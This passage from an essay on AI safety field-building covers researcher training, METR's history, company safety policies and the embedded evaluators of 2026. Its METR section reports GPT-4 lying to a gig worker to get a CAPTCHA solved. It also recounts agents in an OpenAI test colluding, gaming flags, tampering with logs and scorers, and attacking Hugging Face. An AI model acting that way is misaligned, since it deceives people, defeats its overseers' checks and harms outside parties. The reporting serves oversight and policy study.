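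Two other studies found a similar division of labour. In *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics* (2026), an agent wrote the scripts, traced mismatches between the software and the physics, and proposed competing explanations. The researcher kept control of the scientific objective and the final interpretation, and had to approve operations that changed the system's state. The study gives no speed-up factor because the researcher's hours weren't suitably recorded. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a developer's report on building its own AI system, covers 739 research and development tasks, 713 of which involved AI. People mostly delegated running experiments, fixing failures and reporting results, and seldom delegated the decision about what to study. This may reflect habit or caution as much as the agents' limits.

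An agent that received little help may still have needed it. In the tests by Kirgis and colleagues, people helped the agents with logistics, such as supplying passwords, but otherwise left them alone, and experts rejected both papers. Agents may also be bad at knowing when to ask for help. *Position* (2026), a paper on human–agent research teams, reports a small experiment in which an agent could ask a user questions while working on ten research projects. Both the timing and the content of its requests could have been better. A supervisor who waits for questions may therefore not notice when a project goes wrong.

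### Experimental skill, judgement and trust

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. Most wanted *iterators*, researchers who run experiments quickly within an established line of work. But they expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years. Most of the technical organisations expected *connectors*, people who start new lines of research, to become more valuable within two years as AI takes on more of the daily experimental work.

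Interviewees also reported that senior engineers get much more out of AI coding tools than junior ones. Experienced engineers notice when the AI's design is bad, while beginners often accept it and build code that someone later has to rewrite. Coding agents may therefore make it easier to run a first experiment but harder to get hired for being able to run one. These are impressions from interviews, and MATS had not formally checked how accurate the predictions in its 2024 report were.

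Interviewees called *research taste* the most essential skill and the hardest to teach. It means spotting promising directions, scoping projects sensibly and setting priorities without constant guidance. A 12-week fellowship may not be enough to develop it. Some organisations said three months was often too short even to tell independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. Beginners may also have fewer chances to develop taste if AI agents run the kind of experiments from which earlier researchers learned it.

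In a reply to Kidd, one commenter thought that people with expertise in agent foundations would help to oversee AI research on that subject. The commenter thought that how much they would help depended on whether the remaining work needed new concepts or only a lot of labour with existing ones, and on how quickly people lose the ability to judge ideas beyond those they have developed themselves. If they lose it quickly, training people for ten years may be only slightly more useful than training them for two.

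Employers told MATS that the best evidence about a candidate was having worked with the person, or a recommendation from a colleague they already trusted. At the large AI developers, researching a safety method and building it into a product are separate jobs. The second requires years of industry experience and familiarity with the company's systems, so developers mostly fill it from their own staff. A talented newcomer with a team of agents would still lack that trust and experience. In policy work, much of the useful knowledge is about how institutions operate, and people learn it by working in them.

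### The case against training more people

The most obvious objection is that training takes too long. Todd notes that if very capable AI arrives in 2029, a student starting university now might not have graduated. A shorter programme avoids this problem but tends to teach the experimental skills that agents are learning fastest. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, agents beat the ideas of 28 researchers, all of whom had more experience than a typical beginner.

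Organisations may also be unable to use the researchers that programmes train. According to the MATS interviews, the shortage is of senior researchers who can supervise others, and each can take on only a few juniors before quality suffers. A programme that uses these senior researchers as mentors takes time from their research, and its graduates then need supervision from the same small group.

Some trainees will end up making AI more capable. MATS found that one of its 72 respondents, or 1.4%, worked on capabilities. Two others who worked on capabilities replied after the cut-off. Counting them would give 3 of 74, or 4.1%, but MATS considers that figure misleading because other alumni also replied late. Two of the three worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, and one of those two also worked on alignment. The nine-fellowship study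 estimated that about 4.5% of alumni, some 30 people, worked at frontier AI developers but not on their safety teams.

A later figure from MATS's career data is less favourable, with one capabilities job for every eight safety jobs. At that ratio, the programme does net harm only if a capabilities researcher does more than eight times as much harm as a safety researcher does good. Many supporters think a safety researcher does more good than a capabilities researcher does harm, because far fewer people work on safety and each one adds proportionally more. The ratio is less reassuring if some safety jobs also speed up AI, as critics said of the work on RLHF.

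Kidd, in *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*, tried to estimate how many researchers the field needs. He assumed that aligning very capable AI would take as much work as the Apollo programme, which he put at 810,000 researcher-years, that AI would make every safety researcher 30 times as productive, and that the researchers would have three years to do it. Those assumptions imply 810,000 / (30 × 3) = 9,000 researchers. One reply called the exercise too wacky to be informative and the inputs inconsistent with one another. Another objected that some research has to happen in sequence, so extra people may not help. The estimate also depends heavily on the speed-up. The field would need 90,000 people if AI made them 3 times as productive, and 900 if it made them 300 times as productive. Better agents would therefore reduce the number required, provided that the total amount of work stays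 fixed.

### When people should stop entering

By late 2025, employers already expected junior technical roles to shrink, so people considering a technical career had to ask when it would be too late to start. In one forum discussion, a researcher said that giving up alignment work altogether would be justified if several people the researcher respected agreed that alignment was solved, or if people no longer had a comparative advantage over AI at the work. The second reason is weaker than it sounds, because a person who is worse than AI at every task can still be useful while chips are scarce. It would be a good reason once human supervision no longer improved the agents' work.

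Forecasts of when that will happen vary too much to give a single date. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, recorded as MATS was taking applications for summer 2026, Kidd said he planned around a median of 2033 for artificial general intelligence but took seriously a 20% chance that it would arrive by 2028. Todd, speaking later in 2026, described three scenarios, in which AI research is automated within a couple of years, in the early 2030s, or only after a plateau that might last decades. He advised young people to give more weight to the middle scenario, since they can still improve a great deal. Established researchers have less to gain from further preparation and can concentrate on the earliest scenario.

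A simple rule captures his reasoning. Suppose someone will make one main contribution and is deciding whether to train for another year first. Let g be the proportional gain in her ability from that year, and d the chance that her work stops mattering before the year is over. Training is better if

(1 + g) × (1 − d) > 1.

If d is 30%, she should train only if the year makes her at least 43% more effective. A beginner might triple her ability in a year, which would justify training unless d were above two-thirds. A researcher with 15 years' experience might improve by 5%, so even a small chance of running out of time is a reason to start research now. The rule leaves out any useful work she does while training, which makes training look worse than it is. It also assumes that AI won't have the abilities she gains by the time she has trained. For experimental skill, this is the most doubtful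 assumption.

Fortune (2026) describes OpenAI's target for March 2028 as a system that could set its own research questions. If OpenAI succeeds, d will be high for anyone who planned to contribute by setting research questions. Someone who joins to work on policy or run a safety organisation faces a different risk, since 80,000 Hours reports that many organisations are short of people in operations, communications and policy. Some of these people can retrain within a couple of months.

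### A year of training and a year on a narrow result

The four questions about investments give different answers for each kind of thing that a trainee might acquire.

| Question | Narrow technical result | Experimental skill | Research judgement | Trust inside organisations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Will AI soon supply it cheaply? | Often, if a score exists | Mostly | Unclear | Unlikely |
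| Does it need calendar time? | Usually little | Months | Years | Years |
| Do the first AI researchers depend on it? | Only if it makes them safer to use | Partly, for spotting broken experiments | Yes, where no score exists | Yes, where someone must approve or stop their work |
| Will it keep its value? | Until models or training methods change | Perhaps two to five years | Until AI can judge research reliably | Until the person leaves or loses influence |

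Suppose a senior researcher can spend a year either producing one narrow result or training eight newcomers. Six of the eight stay in the field, but three of those would have entered it anyway, so she adds three researchers. If each does a quarter as much useful work per year as she does, the three take 16 months after their training to make up for the year she gave up. If agents could reproduce her result as soon as she finished it, leaving it with only a tenth of its value, the three would make up for it in about seven weeks.

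These numbers are invented and probably make training look worse than it is, because mentors usually keep doing research. MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors at a time. But the calculation assumes that newcomers stay useful after training, which is doubtful if they have learned only to run experiments. A programme that has trainees supervise agents and defend their decisions to an experienced researcher has a better chance of teaching skills that stay useful.

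MATS could test this directly. It has 2,200 applicants for 120 places, so many people narrowly miss selection. It could give these applicants and its graduates the same agent-written research reports, some with planted errors, and count how many errors each group found. The comparison would measure judgement instead of employment and cost far less than another cohort.

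## Evaluation bodies, company safety policies and legal powers

A researcher's good judgement has little effect if she has no access to the model, or if the people who decide on its release can ignore her. Evaluation bodies, company safety policies and legal powers are meant to solve both problems. Some have existed long enough to show how people gain and lose this access and influence.

### From a theory group's side project to METR

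In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, then Paul Christiano's small theory group, hired Beth Barnes to explore independent testing of the most advanced models. Her team, ARC Evals, later described this work in posts collected in PulseAugur's *ARC Evals is now METR*. By March 2023 the team had tested GPT-4 and an early Claude to see whether a model could copy itself to other computers and earn money to keep running. GPT-4 could not, though it persuaded a gig worker to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to have poor eyesight. The team worked under confidentiality agreements and without the access it thought a proper evaluation needed.

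According to METR's *Updates*, the team announced in September 2023 that it would leave the centre and became METR that December. In March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Early that year Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the agents they used internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning.

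The Hugging Face attack began with ExploitGym, a test OpenAI ran in July 2026 in which agents must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they all installed software from the same store, where some noticed traces of other agents and began leaving messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files within a week.

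The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them, a check OpenAI does not seem to have built. So hundreds of agents looked for ways to replace the target software, edit their own logs or tamper with the scoring, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to find out how the scorer worked.

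Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. They had planned a two-day visit, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they asked for better data. They had about 1,300 transcripts, far too much text to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI's handling of the incident was out of scope. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public, and it let the investigators publish only thirty excerpts of raw reasoning, though their private report had contained over a hundred.

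METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free credits for running OpenAI's models. Donors fund it, and committed about $71 million in the six months to August. This removes one conflict of interest, but METR still needs developers to let it in. Wijk and colleagues write that they worried about discouraging developers from letting outsiders investigate future incidents. They say this affected judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

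The terms METR worked under in 2026 varied a great deal.

| Published or begun | Work | What METR could see | Who controlled publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June | Test of GPT-5.6 Sol before release | The model, including its raw reasoning | OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve |
| August | Hugging Face investigation | Transcripts, messages and some staff | OpenAI could redact non-public information |
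| 20 October | Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment risk | Anthropic's internal report only | Anthropic could veto the review |
| 5 November | Estimate of Anthropic's speed-up | Eleven weeks of internal data, and interviews | Anthropic could redact, and METR could disclose that it had |
| From 15 October | Team embedded at Anthropic | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk staff do | No approval needed, with redactions in a few named categories |

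METR (2026) disclosed the June terms at the top of its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. The October review had the weakest terms because METR had agreed to it earlier. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic made no redactions and that no conclusion changed. A veto can still affect a review that nobody blocks, because the reviewers know about the veto.

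### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK government also does this work, through an institute it set up in November 2023, around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park, and renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. In late 2024 the institute and its American counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. A year later it tested models for sabotage, including an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. Its staff also made the argument that people may miss errors in AI-produced research.

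Developers give the institute early access voluntarily. No British law requires it, and the institute cannot stop a release. Testing before release gives the developer time to fix flaws, but the developer decides whether a flaw is serious enough to fix.

The institute has proved fairly durable. It survived a change of governing party in 2024, and its influence has since spread beyond testing. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* reports that the UK's AI minister said the institute would help direct a $675 million national AI fund. This role could compromise the institute if it later has to test products from companies the fund supports. A government can also change such a body's purpose quickly. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, removing the word "safety". The center continued to test models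 but paid less attention to the risks that had led to its creation.

### Safety policies and the laws that resemble them

A week after announcing that it would become independent, ARC Evals proposed what it called responsible scaling policies. Under such a policy, a developer would name dangerous abilities, test its models for them, and commit in advance to what it would do if a model had them. Anthropic's policy, for example, set a threshold at a model that could significantly help someone with a basic science degree make and use a biological weapon. A model past the threshold needs stronger protection against theft and misuse, and the developer must stop if it cannot provide that protection.

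Anthropic adopted the first such policy that month. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve policies that existed by December 2025.

| Element | Policies that include it, out of 12 |
| --- | --- |
| Safeguards when a model goes into use | 12 |
| Some form of internal or external oversight | 12 |
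| Protection of the model against theft | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing that tries to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Company safety policies differ more than a count of their elements suggests. Cohere's covers malware and discriminatory outputs, while Anthropic's covers weapons and automated AI research.

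Governments then wrote similar requirements. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. California's SB 53 goes further, requiring large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that includes thresholds for catastrophic risk. Companies had already tried out versions of these rules by the time lawmakers wrote them, though similar wording doesn't prove that the lawmakers copied the companies' policies. The governor of California signed SB 53 about two years after the ARC Evals proposal, which is fast for a law.

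Under SB 53, a developer can weaken its safety policy more easily than it can abandon it. A developer that changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it still chooses its own thresholds.

### How companies withdrew earlier commitments

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, in July 2023. The team was to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher within four years, using a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had already secured. In May 2024 both leaders resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team, moving its remaining staff elsewhere. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had become a lower priority than products. Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI never delivered the promised fifth.

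The promise had no enforcement mechanism. Nobody outside OpenAI could check the allocation, and the team depended on the executives it competed with for chips. In those ten months the team produced its main research result, Burns and colleagues' weak-to-strong generalisation, which Anthropic's agents took up in 2026, long after the team had ended.

Anthropic's policy changed more gradually. Earlier versions committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that commitment for cases where Anthropic lacks a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Eleven weeks earlier, METR had counted Anthropic among the eight companies with conditions for halting development.

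The argument for the change is that if the most careful developer stops and the others don't, the others set the pace. But a developer has the most to lose from pausing when a competitor is close behind, which is also when it is most tempted to skip safeguards. A pledge to pause that lapses in that situation gives little protection.

Under the revised policy, Anthropic also publishes regular risk reports, which METR reviews. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders could not have made this assessment in 2023. Anthropic still decides how to respond, within the policy it wrote.

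### What came of the pledges of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with much the same access as employees. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Later that month Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord that calls for independent auditors.

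Apollo Research had explained why such access matters in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outside tests usually covered only a model's final version, shortly before release. The Hugging Face attack came from behaviour that arose much earlier, so those tests could not have caught it.

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had begun work. The team has six people, with company laptops and office space, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR is the only evaluator with employee-level access. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, still need the company's permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

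Anthropic also chose Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already had a joint business group. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, and Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic lists independence as a requirement, so it is hard to see how Accenture qualifies.

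OpenAI's version is narrower. On 16 November it named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models covertly work against their developers. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests. METR is examining the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Goodfire mainly helps OpenAI's own researchers look inside models during training.

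Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts it but is not on an agreed list, and that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way, but it may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the terms don't meet Altman's promise, which OpenAI's announcement did not mention. OpenAI says no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

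In October OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken rules on handling sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but the firings may still discourage other employees from speaking to assessors.

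By late November, both companies had let evaluators in, Anthropic on terms close to its pledge and OpenAI on weaker ones. METR's report on Anthropic's speed-up did not result from these pledges, since that work began months earlier. Apollo warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on development decisions. The test will be whether a developer changes a training run or delays a release because of an embedded evaluator's findings.

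Governments can use their legal powers without a company's invitation. Illinois passed an audit law in 2026, though the usefulness of a required audit depends on the auditor's access and independence, which evaluators are now negotiating with companies. California used existing powers to sue OpenAI in the week of the company's announcement, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A court has yet to weigh these allegations. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, says that attorneys general also obtained commitments on safety decisions when OpenAI restructured, and that OpenAI's non-profit parent kept full control over those decisions. If this is correct, charity law has provided the strongest legal control over an AI developer's safety decisions.

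### Who will direct AI research labour

Researchers' standing with AI developers may also determine which research AI does. One reader replied to *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* that AI agents will pursue a line of research only if company leaders, or agents they trust, choose it. Researchers should therefore build their credibility and a widely accepted case for why their research matters. They should also stay on good terms with developers, who may soon want experts to supervise large numbers of agents.

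Another reader thought this was wrong about who will decide what AI works on. No developer keeps a lead for long, and several have plenty of computing power. If just one of them sells access to a model close to the best, outsiders can use it to work on whatever they like, as they already do. On this view, researchers should learn to use AI agents well and don't need to persuade any executive.

The first side answered that companies will keep more of their computing power once AI can speed up their own research. The second replied that selling access will stay profitable because building models and using them are different businesses, and that alignment research may not need much computing power anyway. Another reader doubted that sales would continue, since every developer might eventually find that a public model was too useful to hackers, or that running businesses with the model paid better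 than renting it out. Even a short delay could then matter, because a 90-day gap might come to equal the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

Later events partly support each side. A small grant would cover the agents' costs in either the weak-to-strong experiment or the tests by Kirgis and colleagues. But the models that sped up Anthropic's research in 2026 were not for sale. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Outsiders also could not have repeated the experiment in which Sonnet 5 worked on an early Opus 4.8, because only Anthropic had that version.

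About 1,490 days separated GPT-2 from GPT-4, so progress would have to be more than 16 times as fast as it was then for a 90-day gap to match that jump. METR's central estimate for October 2026 was about twice the old rate, so a 90-day delay would equal roughly six months of earlier progress. That would handicap an outsider but not shut her out. At ten times the old rate, the delay would equal two and a half years of earlier progress, and the first side would be mostly right.

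The answer may also differ by subject. A theorist who wants an agent to work on decision theory needs a good model and patience. Someone studying how a frontier model comes to deceive people needs its training records, which only its developer can share. Embedded evaluators have such access, but mostly to check the developer's claims, and they can't direct the developer's agents.

### Footholds and narrow results compared

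Evaluation bodies take longer to establish themselves with AI developers than researchers take to produce most narrow results. Four years passed between Barnes joining the Alignment Research Center and METR staff getting desks at Anthropic. Much of that time went into building a reputation. METR staff had said that developers' willingness to share access held them back more than any lack of people or expertise, and adding AI agents would not have removed that limit.

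Still, most of what evaluators gained in 2026 came within about three months of the Hugging Face attack. On 28 July, METR published a list of the questions an outside investigation should answer and the access it would need, including, The Decoder reports, running the models involved and interviewing staff. The next evening, METR researchers were at OpenAI. Years of preparation had put METR in a position to be invited, but companies and politicians probably wanted outsiders involved only because of the incident.

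Narrow results and footholds also lose value in different ways. A training recipe becomes obsolete when models change, but the paper remains available for anyone to adapt. A foothold can disappear suddenly and leave little behind, as the Superalignment team did. Footholds also need constant upkeep. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys to public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but an evaluator could lose the trust its access depends on if it had a serious leak.

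If an agreement with one developer has a 30% chance of ending in any year, it has a 49% chance (0.7 × 0.7) of lasting two years. An evaluator with three such agreements has an 87% chance of still having at least one after two years, if they end independently. They probably don't, since a new government or a more intense race could end all three together. Positions with different foundations, such as a company agreement, a state law and a public institute, are less likely to fail for the same reason.

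AI can do much of the work once an outside body has access to a developer or authority over it. Agents already read transcripts for METR, and they could run tests or draft a standard. Research agents could also make existing access more useful, because a team of six can examine far more of a developer's training data with good agents than without them. But agents can do little to shorten a legislative session. If a developer builds agents that audit its own models cheaply, it may see less reason to let outsiders in, although it would then be checking itself.
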